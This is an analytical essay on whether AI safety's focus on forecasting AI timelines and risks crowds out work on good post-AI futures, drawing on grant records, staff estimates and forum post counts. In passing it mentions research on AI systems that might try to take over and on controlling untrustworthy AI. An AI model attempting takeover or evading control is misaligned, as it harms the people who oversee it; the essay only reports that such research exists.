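# Does AI safety's emphasis on forecasting crowd out work on good end states?

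## What are forecasting, end-state work and crowding out?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations that declare this as their aim. Its members put a good deal of effort into predicting the transition, the period in which AI comes to match and then far exceed human ability across most work. They estimate when it will come and how likely it is to end in disaster. Some of them complain that hardly anyone asks what a good world after the transition would be.

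The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, made the complaint in *Viatopia* (January 2026), an essay for Forethought, the research group where he works. He wrote that "almost no one has articulated a positive vision for what comes after superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. He acknowledged that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have described particular benefits, such as cures for diseases and general abundance, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has written a book about how life could have meaning once nobody needs to work. MacAskill regards these as fragments. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he called the vision behind the race to human-level AI "just a void" and admitted that he too had "no clue" what the good society would look like.

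In his essay, MacAskill does not blame forecasting for the gap. Marcus Abramovitch, for about a year the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argued in *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) that forecasting had diverted money from other causes and used up thousands of person-years. But he compared forecasting with successes in getting hens out of cages, malaria prevention and AI legislation, not with work on visions of the future. The two complaints can be combined into a further claim that neither man made: so few people work on good end states because so many are busy forecasting.

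### Forecasts and scenarios

Timelines forecasting estimates when AI will reach stated levels of ability or effect. A recent example is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), released on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes forecasts and scenarios. It forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely on AI systems alone to do its research than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds of its arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

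Risk forecasting means estimating how likely AI is to cause particular harms, up to human extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will have killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow.

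Judgmental forecasting means putting probabilities on well-defined questions and pooling the estimates, in tournaments, expert panels or prediction markets. People use it for both timelines and risks. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI tools to aid forecasting and reasoning, applies the term to cases where no statistical model or trend line yields the answer and the forecaster has to make a judgment call. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a typical example. Forecasters estimated how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and when they would agree if so. AGI was defined as a commercially available system that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks,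 at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the date at 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the date at 2047.

Those dates are two decades later than the AI Futures Project's, partly because the questions differed and partly because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate. But much of the gap reflects disagreement, since Lifland and his co-authors also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

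Other people can score forecasts of this kind, which matters a great deal to funders. Coefficient Giving asks for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best score, on average, when she states her real belief. The most familiar is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. If she really believes 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. No comparable rule exists for scoring a description of a good society.

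A scenario is a detailed story of how events could unfold, and writers use scenarios both to predict and to recommend. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) aimed to predict accurately how AI would develop from the systems of 2025 to superhuman ones, and said that their scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". In July 2026 much the same team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Announcing it, the AI Futures Project said it had now tried "both forecasting and planning". Coefficient Giving, by contrast, separates scenario analysis from probabilistic forecasting. Anyone measuring the effort that goes into forecasting therefore has to decide first whether to count *AI 2027*, and that decision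 can change the size of the imbalance between forecasting and end-state work.

### End-state work

End-state work is research on what a good world after the transition would be like. It covers plans for a finished utopia, but also good intermediate conditions, such as MacAskill's "viatopia" (a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be), and good procedures for choosing among futures.

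MacAskill described two ways to prepare for the transition to AGI to 80,000 Hours. One is end-state work, which means picturing a future with AGI "that we feel really good about", then reasoning backwards to the ways humanity might miss it. The other is to model what human-level AI would change over the following decade and see which problems turn up, which is forecasting in the ordinary sense. The same researcher can do both in a week, so it is hard to count how many people work on each.

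People often confuse end-state work with preventing catastrophe. *AI 2040* shows how easily this happens. The AI Futures Project calls it a "positive vision" for avoiding catastrophe and reaching "a flourishing future", but the papers that set out its policies cover verification, covert AI projects, research transparency, security and how fast to scale up AI capabilities. A plan for governing space is listed under speculative analysis. Most of this work is about surviving the transition and avoiding dictatorship, so *AI 2040* should count only partly as end-state work.

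People may also confuse end-state work with any effort to improve the surviving future. Suppose a lawyer stops a democracy from sliding into authoritarian rule after powerful AI arrives. She has probably made the future better without needing a theory of where society should be heading. End-state work tries to supply at least part of such a theory. It may turn out to be a worse way of improving the future than work like the lawyer's.

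The division between forecasting and end-state work should be kept separate from the division between Surviving and Flourishing in Forethought's *better futures*, a series on how good the future could be. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value, and Flourishing is how much of its possible value the future achieves if humanity does avoid that. Forethought's division sorts work by what it is meant to improve, while the division between forecasting and end-state work sorts it by what the researcher does. A forecast can therefore be about Flourishing, as when the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance that two more of the largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040 at roughly 25%, given rapid AI progress. Work that serves survival, such as a chip-verification scheme, can involve little or no forecasting.

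Evidence about one division therefore does not settle the other. Even if the field spent twenty times as much on Surviving as on Flourishing, the whole difference could come from technical research on making AI systems safe, with very little spent on forecasting.

### Imbalance and crowding out

Forecasting crowds out end-state work if there would have been more end-state work had there been less forecasting. The term comes from economics, where the standard case is government borrowing that pushes up interest rates and so reduces private investment. Crowding out is different from an imbalance, which means only that, for example, more researchers work on forecasts than on end states. Nobody can observe how much end-state work there would have been with less forecasting, so a claim of crowding out always rests on an estimate.

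*Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics and non-COVID-19 research production* estimated how much other medical research would have been published without the pandemic, by projecting the publication pattern from January 2019 to January 2020 through the end of 2020. For nine journals, it projected 1,632 non-COVID-19 studies between February and December. The journals published 1,344, or 18% fewer.

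An 18% shortfall may have causes other than crowding out. *Collateral damage* predicted that if COVID-19 was drawing away money and staff, research on other serious diseases would suffer more than research outside medicine. Instead, it found that publication rates had dropped for subjects both inside and outside medicine. It suggests that lockdowns may have slowed everybody, and notes that the US National Institutes of Health received extra money for COVID-19, which therefore did not have to come out of other medical grants. Crowding out is harder to study in AI safety because forecasting did not arrive in a particular month, so there is no clean earlier trend to project.

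The simplest way for forecasting to displace end-state work is through a shared budget. If a funder with a fixed budget gives a forecasting platform a million dollars, it has a million less for everything else. A funder with money in reserve can support the platform without taking money from other work. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026 and has continued to make key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. Forecasting proposals there presumably compete with other AI proposals more directly than before. Even so, a forecasting grant displaces only the next proposal in the ranking, which can be an end-state proposal only if someone has submitted one.

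Researchers' time is scarcer than money in a small group, and in one documented case planning delayed forecasting, the reverse of the complaint that forecasting crowds out other work. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the August forecast was late partly because of the "crunch to publish" *AI 2040*. But the planning research also led them to simulate the leading AI company's training run explicitly, which they think improved their estimates of how fast AI will advance after it automates coding. This example covers one team over a few months, and it is indirect evidence about end-state work because most of *AI 2040* is not about end states.

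Forecasting could also crowd out end-state work by drawing attention and prestige away from it. Abramovitch thinks forecasting persists because it has become part of the culture of effective altruists and rationalists, and because it is fun: "you get to be right when others are wrong". He compares it to the board games he plays, except that nobody claims the board games improve the world. If he is right that forecasting is fun, this weakens the case for crowding out. He suspects that more time goes into part-time forecasting on sites like Manifold than into full-time forecasting jobs, and most people who gave up that hobby would probably take up another one rather than work on the theory of the good society. Prestige could still crowd out end-state work among professionals, if bright newcomers see that a good forecasting record earns a reputation and a good essay on end states does not.

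Forecasts can also change what seems worth doing. Unlike the other effects, this one depends on what a forecast says and hardly at all on the resources spent producing it. Lifland and colleagues concluded that a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027 and went straight on to call a pause or a substantial slowing of AI development "incredibly urgent". A reader who agrees may well drop work that would take ten years to produce results. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute and so has a stake in the question, replied to Abramovitch that forecasts of AI timelines drive "a huge amount of career decision-making". But forecasts can also draw people towards end-state work. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that shorter timelines were one of his reasons for moving into his present work, which includes asking what a good future looks like. Closing every forecasting organisation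 would not undo this influence, because people would go on believing the last forecast they read.

### Other reasons for an imbalance

Forecasting and end-state work could differ in size without one crowding out the other. The difference might come from what funders and peers are able to reward. Coefficient Giving describes quantitative forecasting as estimating the odds of events "and later checking those estimates against reality", so a grant-maker can judge forecasters by their track record. She has little evidence of that kind for end-state work, and MacAskill himself expects that any utopia designed today would appal our descendants. If funders favour work they can check, cutting forecasting would move the money to the next most checkable work, perhaps tests of AI systems, and end-state work would not grow.

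I find that explanation plausible only up to a point.

Accuracy is easy to check for forecasts about an election or next year's benchmark scores, but no one can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. Usefulness is even harder to check. Abramovitch mainly complains that he cannot find decisions that forecasts improved, and Rosenberg answers that many of the details must stay confidential.

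The two activities might also be independent, drawing on different people and funding. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals lists machine learning, statistics, decision science and forecasting experience as relevant backgrounds, while MacAskill says a background in ethics and philosophy is useful for his kind of research. The largest sums in forecasting have gone to commercial prediction markets, whose investors would not otherwise have funded moral philosophy. Abramovitch reports that two of these, Kalshi and Polymarket, have each raised billions of dollars.

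Forecasts may instead prompt planning, making the two complements, where more of one leads to more of the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that *AI 2027* would start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures", and members of the same team then spent most of a year on a recommendation. MacAskill's change of direction also fits this account. On this account, there is little end-state work despite forecasting, and there would be even less without it.

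### A worked example

Some invented numbers help show how much the difference matters. Suppose the field has 100 researcher-years available in a year, with 30 going to forecasting, 5 to end-state work and 65 to everything else. Forecasting then loses 10 of its researcher-years. The displacement rate is the gain in end-state work divided by the reduction in forecasting.

If the ten spread over the other work in proportion to its present size, end-state work receives 5/70 of them, because it makes up 5 of the 70 researcher-years outside forecasting. That is 10 × 5/70, or about 0.7, and the displacement rate is 0.07. Other assumptions give very different answers:

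| What happens when ten researcher-years leave forecasting | End-state work afterwards | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten move to end-state work | 15 | 1 |
| They spread in proportion over the other work | 5.7 | 0.07 |
| Five leave the field and five spread in proportion | 5.4 | 0.04 |
| None move to end-state work | 5 | 0 |
| None move, and one end-state researcher-year also disappears for want of forecasts to prompt it | 4 | −0.1 |

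Every row starts with the same six-to-one imbalance, so the ratio alone isn't enough to work out the displacement rate, or even whether it is positive.

The proportional case is the natural guess for anyone who doesn't know where forecasters would go. A gain of 0.7 researcher-years would be a 14% rise in end-state work, which people in so small a field would notice. But even if all 30 researcher-years left forecasting and spread out proportionally, end-state work would grow only from 5 to about 7.1. A funder who wanted to double it would do far better to hire five people for it directly, from anywhere. The rate may also depend on the direction of movement. An expansion of forecasting could have drawn in people who would otherwise have worked on end states, and whose skills and jobs now keep them from switching.

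### What evidence would tell the cases apart

The most direct evidence of crowding out is what funders and forecasters would have chosen instead of forecasting. Grant-makers could disclose which proposals they narrowly rejected when they funded forecasting, and forecasters could say what they would otherwise have done. The displacement rate is high only if end-state projects appear often in both sets of answers, and it is near zero if they almost never appear, even if forecasting receives far more resources overall.

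Timing helps to distinguish the explanations. If forecasting crowds out end-state work, end-state work should fall below its earlier trend when forecasting expands and recover at least partly when forecasting shrinks. If a common cause holds back end-state work, every kind of work that is hard to assess should be scarce, whether or not forecasting is growing, and a prize or a respected journal for end-state research should increase that research without affecting forecasting. If the two are complements, end-state work should increase after influential forecasts, and the people who start it should name those forecasts among their reasons, as MacAskill did. If the two are independent, there should be no pattern linking them and very little overlap in staff, applicants or funders.

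The closure of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund is not a clean test of crowding out, because the funder still makes forecasting grants. A narrower test may be possible. In February 2026, while the fund was still judging proposals from its last call, it told applicants that it expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. It had planned grants of about $8–10 million for that call. Applicants who missed out for this reason resemble the ten departing researcher-years in the example, and one could track where they went. They are not a typical sample, though, because the call was for AI tools, and an engineer who fails to get money for a forecasting system has many likelier options than working on the philosophy of good futures.

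## Where do the money and the staff go?

On the best available figures, forecasting gets about 3% of the money and staff in AI safety, and end-state work gets less than 1%. Both figures are rough, and the second depends heavily on how much of the work at the organisation Forethought counts as end-state work.

### Forecasting grants

Most public information about forecasting funding comes from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz provide most of its funds. Open Philanthropy had supported forecasting projects since 2015 but made forecasting an official focus area only on 19 February 2024, as Benjamin Tereick announced in *New Grantmaking Program* (2024). The team had two full-time employees, Tereick and Javier Prieto, who came from the AI governance team that had previously handled forecasting grants. They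 were interested in global health as well as catastrophic risks, so the programme was not only about AI.

By then the foundation had made several of its largest forecasting grants, which a reader listed in a comment on Tereick's announcement. ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, received $7,993,780 for two platforms to answer policymakers' questions. The Forecasting Research Institute received $6,305,675 to build a platform and test forecasting techniques, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*. After the programme began, the foundation gave the institute a further $10,080,000 over three years, the largest of these grants, which it announced in *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* in February 2025. The forecasting site Metaculus received successive grants of $5.5 million, $3 million and $2.75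 million for its platform, and another $100,000 for a tournament on AI.

Some forecasting money came from the foundation's AI programme rather than its forecasting programme. The AI programme gave $1,071,000 for a panel of experts who forecast AI's abilities and effects (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel*) and $100,000 for a test of how well language models forecast (*Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark*). It also gave $4,132,488 over two years to Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in machine learning partly to forecast advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* reproduces the foundation's description of that grant.

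The table adds up these grants and a few smaller ones to the same organisations.

| Recipient | Grants outside the AI programme | Grants from the AI programme |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | $16.9 million | $1.2 million |
| Metaculus | $11.4 million | $0.5 million |
| ARLIS | $8.0 million | none listed |
| Epoch AI | none listed | $4.1 million (2025 grant only) |
| Total | $36.3 million | $5.8 million |

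The columns only roughly separate AI forecasting from the rest. Metaculus and ARLIS used their $19.4 million mainly for general platforms, where people forecast wars and elections as well as AI. Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, says most of its funding has gone to forecasting about AI or to automating forecasting research. If he is right, much of the $16.9 million belongs with AI forecasting, even though the AI programme did not pay for it.

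According to a second-hand source, the forecasting programme made over 30 grants, totalling about $50 million. The table lists only about a dozen grants in its first column, so the count remains unconfirmed. The $50 million looks about right for all the foundation's forecasting grants since 2015, but too high for the two years in which forecasting had its own programme. At least $23.1 million in the table's first column dates from before the programme began, and a commenter on Abramovitch's post against forecasting put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. Those two sums and the 2024 grant to Metaculus come to $41.7 million, not counting any other grants from 2024 or 2026.

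Abramovitch's own estimate is higher, at nearly $100 million from effective altruist funders. He counts grants to the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus, and millions each for the Good Judgment Project, the Swift Centre and Sage, which teach forecasting or build tools for it. He also counts investments in the prediction market Manifold, though investors, unlike grantmakers, may get their money back. He leaves out the billions that Kalshi and Polymarket raised commercially. He doesn't list the amounts, so nobody can check the total. Open Philanthropy's records account for perhaps half of it, and the rest would have to come from other funders and the Manifold investments.

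He also doesn't mention Epoch AI or the AI Futures Project, so his $100 million mostly covers the forecasting profession and its platforms. We can infer little from it about how much the AI safety community spends on predicting AI.

Coefficient Giving wound down the programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund, just over two years after Tereick's announcement. In the fund's last call for applications, Coefficient Giving expected a typical successful applicant to receive between $100,000 and $1 million. It gave no reason for closing the fund in its notice of 25 February 2026, but a shortage of money is unlikely to be the cause. Alexander Berger wrote in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published between the notice and the closure, that nearly every fund at Coefficient Giving had a higher budget for 2026.

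### Programmes for good futures

Forethought provides the clearest figures for work on good end states. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026 and employ the equivalent of about 13 full-time staff. With enough funding to expand, it would spend $5.1 million and employ the equivalent of 16. It asked donors for $3.9 million to cover the larger plan until June 2027.

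The $10.08 million for the Forecasting Research Institute covers three years. That is about $3.4 million a year, which is less than Forethought's smaller budget for one year. The institute has other income, but comparing a multi-year grant for forecasting with an annual budget for end-state work exaggerates the imbalance in funding.

Much of Forethought's work is not about end states, however. Its research topics for 2026 included the character of AI systems, coups that use AI, deals with AI systems that might otherwise try to take over, and space governance. Only its work on better futures was directly about end states. That work covered, for example, whether liberal democracy is enough to reach a near-best future and whether to leave some decisions to later generations.

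The items in Forethought's newsletter from 17 October to 18 November 2026 give a similar impression. Two of the twelve were mainly about good futures. One was an essay on the duration of the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before making irreversible choices. The other was a podcast episode, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). Three others dealt with how fast AI is progressing or could progress, so the best-known organization working on end states published more that month about the pace of AI than about where society should be heading. A month of newsletters is a poor measure of how researchers spend their time, but if a sixth of Forethought's effort goes to end-state work, that comes to about $700,000 and two people a year.

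The Future of Life Institute is a much larger organisation that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists a Futures programme alongside its policy work. The programme tries to provide positive visions, which the institute says are in "short supply". *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* describes the programme's projects, which include a website with 13 scenarios of advanced AI, some good and some bad, a worldbuilding competition, a screenwriting competition and a podcast about life in 2045. The project closest to research is *AI Pathways*, by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies. It describes one future in which people keep AI systems as controllable tools, and another in which they favour decentralised and defensive technology.

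The Future of Life Institute's page for these projects gives no budget. Its *2025 Audited Financial Statements* report $26.7 million in grants, up from $7.3 million in its *2024 Audited Financials*, and $17.6 million for "other programs", up from $8.6 million. Neither set of accounts lists the Futures programme separately among the main expenses. The only programme employee identified is a full-time director, whose pay of $260,134 appears in the tax data at Grantable's *Future of Life Institute*. When the institute had a little over 20 employees, it said most of them worked on policy, outreach and grant-making. The Futures team is therefore probably small, but outsiders cannot tell whether the programme costs half a million dollars or several million.

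The Foresight Institute does not appear to publish a separate budget or headcount for Existential Hope, its programme for positive visions of the future. The institute's page for its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* lists the programme as one of six focus areas, which also include nanotechnology and longevity. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* puts the whole institute's revenue at $9.36 million for the 2024 financial year. Dividing that by six would only be a guess at the programme's budget, since there is no evidence that the areas receive equal shares.

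### Newer grants

In June 2026 Coefficient Giving announced a funding call that is close to end-state work, but not quite the same. According to *Funding Opportunity* (2026), Arizona State University's notice to its researchers, Coefficient expected to spend $10–30 million on health and wellbeing in a world with transformative AI, above all in poorer countries. The money is for research, policy and field-building, not for developing new AI tools for particular diseases. The call concerns life during and after the transition, but it funds work on how to reach an outcome already assumed to be good, which is better health and wellbeing for people who now have the least. End-state work would also examine what else a good society needs.

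EA Funds, which pools donations from people in the effective altruism movement, set out its priorities more explicitly when it launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026. The fund will mainly support technical safety and governance, and it lists forecasting among the areas that serve those goals. It will also consider "flourishing futures", but it expects these, digital sentience and similar subjects to be "a small minority of grants". This ranks forecasting above end-state work, although the fund's main focus includes governance after artificial general intelligence arrives, some of which could be end-state work under another name. The fund is also small. It started with about $1 million, and its grants will usually be below $150,000.

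The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gives most of its money to reducing AI risk. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which covers all 89 organisations the fund supported that year, estimates that $29.4 million of the $34.3 million total went to AI. Forecasting shared roughly $2.1 million with fertility, longevity, mathematics and several other causes. The analysis has no category for end-state work, but some end-state work may be counted under AI, since the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* quotes "positive moralities" as one of Tallinn's stated priorities.

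Low spending today could also be deliberate. In Forethought's podcast episode on philanthropy, MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed why donors might do well to spend on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress after AI takes over AI research. A donor who accepts that argument would hold some money back until AI can do the research cheaply, so anyone judging by her current giving would underestimate how much she cares about good futures.

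### Shares of the whole field

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is a running list of the field's funders, with best guesses for those that do not publish totals. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $550 million, including $400 million from Coefficient Giving, but some money is counted twice because certain funders give through others. The Forecasting Fund's $15.9 million, which is additional to that $400 million, equals about 3% of the total, and Forethought's $4.1 million equals 0.7%.

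The best source on staff numbers is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many people worked at each. For non-technical organisations, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. He put each organisation in one category and added up the numbers.

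Readers pointed out several weaknesses in McAleese's count. One, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said that it covered only people at AI safety organisations, and so missed many academics and several Chinese groups. He estimated that his own centre had about 18 technical full-time equivalents, rather than McAleese's 10. Another reader, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for his centre worked on matters relevant to transformative AI. McAleese accepted much of this. His totals could easily be wrong by a third, but the group would still be small.

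He categorized only Epoch AI as forecasting, and listed it in both of his tables, with 5 full-time equivalents in the technical table and 20 in the other. He put the AI Futures Project (5) under advocacy and AI Impacts (3), known for surveying AI researchers about the future, under research. Together the three groups have 33 full-time equivalents, or 3% of the field. Neither table includes the Forecasting Research Institute or Metaculus, so the true figure for forecasting is higher.

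McAleese's count has no category for end-state work. He listed 8 full-time equivalents at the Forethought Foundation, founded in 2018. That body closed in 2024, according to EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*, so he presumably meant the present Forethought, a separate organisation that MacAskill also co-founded. He listed the Future of Life Institute, with 10 people, under advocacy and left out the Foresight Institute. Formation Research adds two people who study the risk of lock-in, in which a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to reverse. Even if everyone at Forethought and Formation Research counts as working on end states, that is 10 people out of 1,100.

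| What counts as end-state work | Full-time equivalents | Forecasters for each one |
|---|---|---|
| All of Forethought and Formation Research | 10 | 3.3 |
| All of Forethought | 8 | 4.1 |
| A sixth of Forethought | 1.3 | 25 |

The estimated ratio of forecasting staff to end-states staff ranges from about three to one to twenty-five to one, depending on who is counted. The highest ratio needs particular caution because it includes only the Forethought staff who meet a strict test but everyone at Epoch AI, where many staff collect data and never publish a forecast. None of these ratios can be used to check Forethought's guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, which is based on a different division of the field.

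Either way, forecasting is a small part of the field. About 3% of the people McAleese counted work on it.

### Did closing the Forecasting Fund help end-state work?

If forecasting grants were taking money from end-state work, Coefficient Giving's closure of its Forecasting Fund should have freed some of that money. The amount depends on how much its forecasting grants fell, since it still makes some from its other funds. Abramovitch, who welcomed the closure, still expects it to give at least $5 million a year to forecasting in 2026 and 2027. If he is right, the closure has freed at most $11 million a year compared with 2025. That would be a small sum for Coefficient Giving but more than two and a half times Forethought's budget, so even a fraction of it would make a visible difference to end-state work.

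Little in the funder's approach suggests that the money would go there. Berger wrote in his letter that Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to make an extra dollar do equal good in every fund, moving money wherever it would do more. Recently it has found many of the best proposals in technical AI safety, where its grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. That increase was seven times what the Forecasting Fund gave in 2025. If end-state work is losing out on money at Coefficient Giving, technical safety is a much bigger competitor than forecasting.

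After three of Coefficient Giving's long-serving AI strategists left in 2025, Berger named Forethought and METR as good places for the kind of work they did, which his organisation could support "in some cases". He did not mention moving any forecasting money to either organisation. Coefficient Giving had already endorsed Forethought and recommended it to other donors while the Forecasting Fund was still open. The health and wellbeing call of June 2026 is about the right size to have absorbed the savings, but nothing on record connects it to them.

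The public record does not show whether any money moved from forecasting to end-state work, because the funder, Coefficient Giving, does not appear to have disclosed what it did with the fund's unspent budget.

Forethought could have used the money. During its hiring round in late 2025, its head wrote in an appeal to donors that the group might soon find more people it wanted to hire than it could afford. A fundraiser has an obvious reason to say this, but he was describing applicants who had already impressed him. A lack of candidates was therefore probably not what held back end-state work, at least at Forethought.

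Some evidence also comes from QURI, a group that makes tools for forecasting and estimation and has been winding down in 2026. In a discussion under *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, a member of the group recalled that two funders interested in its kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and the Forecasting Fund, had "both closed fairly quickly". He said most effective altruist funders now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk, and he did not mention good futures. This is one person's impression, but it matches where Coefficient Giving's money has gone.

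A later rise in end-state funding would be hard to attribute to the closure, because AI safety funding is growing in general. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants to reach $1 billion in 2026, although Berger warned in March that they might not increase dramatically. Growth in earlier years seems to have come from new money. A quick look in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) at giving to causes that affect the long-term future found that AI had received more than in the previous five years or so, while the other areas had received about the same.

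## What do publications and forum debates show about attention?

On the discussion sites where much of the AI safety community publishes, posts about forecasting outnumber posts about good futures, perhaps by eight to one. This ratio is even less reliable than the staff figures because it depends on which subject labels count as end-state work. A broader choice of labels brings it close to one to one.

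A lot of AI safety research first appears on LessWrong, where users sort posts by attaching labels to them, often several to one post. These were some of the totals in August 2026:

| Label | Subject | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting & Prediction | forecasting on any topic | 596 |
| AI Timelines | when AI will reach given abilities | 552 |
| AI Takeoff | how fast AI will improve once it is near human level | 413 |
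| Human Values | what people value and why | 275 |
| Coherent Extrapolated Volition | a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly | 89 |
| Fun Theory | what would keep life worth living in a utopia | 71 |
| Utopia | what extremely good futures look like | 36 |

There are fifteen posts on timelines for every one on utopia. Including posts on fun theory lowers the ratio to about five to one, and adding those on human values and coherent extrapolated volition lowers it to 1.2 to one. That last figure overstates the amount of end-state work, since it counts some posts twice and many posts on human values are about how to teach them to a machine. But anyone who quotes the fifteen-to-one ratio has to explain why it excludes every post on fun theory, human values and coherent extrapolated volition.

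The site has no label for the long reflection, but the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, does. Its *Long reflection* page listed 18 posts in June 2026, and its *Flourishing futures* page listed 37, the newest from April 2025. One post is on both lists, so together they hold 54 different posts. The forum's *AI forecasting* page listed about 430 in April 2026, which gives the ratio of eight to one.

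Technical work gets far more attention than forecasting or work on good end states, just as it gets far more money. LessWrong has 1,493 posts on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, and 771 on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Posts on timelines make up just under 3% of the site's roughly 20,000 AI posts.

### What the labels get wrong

Some of the 430 posts on AI forecasting contain no forecasting. At least nine are job adverts, six of them for Epoch AI, and another is a podcast episode about whether the United States is conscious. The list also includes criticism of forecasting, such as Miles Brundage's *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, so the number of posts overstates enthusiasm for the subject.

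Two posts on the AI forecasting list are also on the list for flourishing futures: a link to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei's essay on the benefits AI could bring, and an announcement of the Future of Life Institute's podcast about hopeful futures. Subtracting one list's total from the other's would count these posts on both sides. The EA Forum also has a separate label for timelines, but adding its total to the forecasting total would count some posts twice, because several of the most popular timelines posts are also labeled AI forecasting.

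Every post counts once, whatever its length. A one-minute announcement of Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* counts as one post, and so does a one-minute link to Ajeya Cotra's long report on AI timelines. The count therefore understates work on both good end states and forecasting, and finding out which it understates more would require adding up pages or hours of work.

The labels also separate prediction from evaluation, though a good deal of writing does both. Bradford Saad's highlights from *Futures with Digital Minds: Expert Forecasts in 2025* appear under AI forecasting. Digital minds are computer systems that have experiences of their own. Experts who predict when they will arrive have to decide what would count as having experiences, and anyone who uses the predictions has to decide how much the welfare of such minds matters. For people who expect most future beings to be digital,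 that welfare is a large part of a good future. LessWrong files 153 posts under the rights and welfare of AI systems, and a count of posts on utopia includes none of them.

Writing on economics is also hard to sort into forecasting or work on end states. LessWrong has 152 posts on the economic consequences of AGI, which can be forecasts of growth and wages or arguments about who should own what. The EA Forum puts *The Inequality We Might Want*, a proposal for redistributing income during the transition, under AI forecasting, although its title expresses a view about what would be desirable. ForeWord's *Sitemap* (2026) lists the titles of the 2026 posts in Forethought's newsletter. One is on whether automation will cause runaway inequality, which could reasonably go in either category, and another is on why "moral public goods" matter for getting a good future.

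Some work never reaches the forums. Early in 2024, MacAskill wrote that there was excitement about work on the long reflection that the EA Forum did not yet show. Will Aldred later compiled *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024), which calls the area perhaps the highest priority in effective altruism. Academic philosophy and economics contain much work on the good society that no forum user has labelled, and academic forecasting research must be missing too. Forum counts are therefore a poor substitute for a count of research papers by subject.

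### The debate week of March 2025

From 17 to 23 March 2025, the EA Forum asked its users how they would divide effort between survival and the quality of the future. *Announcing* (Tremlett, 2025) asked them to vote on the statement that, "on the margin", making "our extinction" less likely is a better use of effort than improving the futures in which we survive. "On the margin" meant for the next talented person or funder with no existing preference. Footnotes defined "our" as referring to all intelligent life that originated on Earth, and limited the second option to means other than reducing extinction risk so that the two options didn't overlap.

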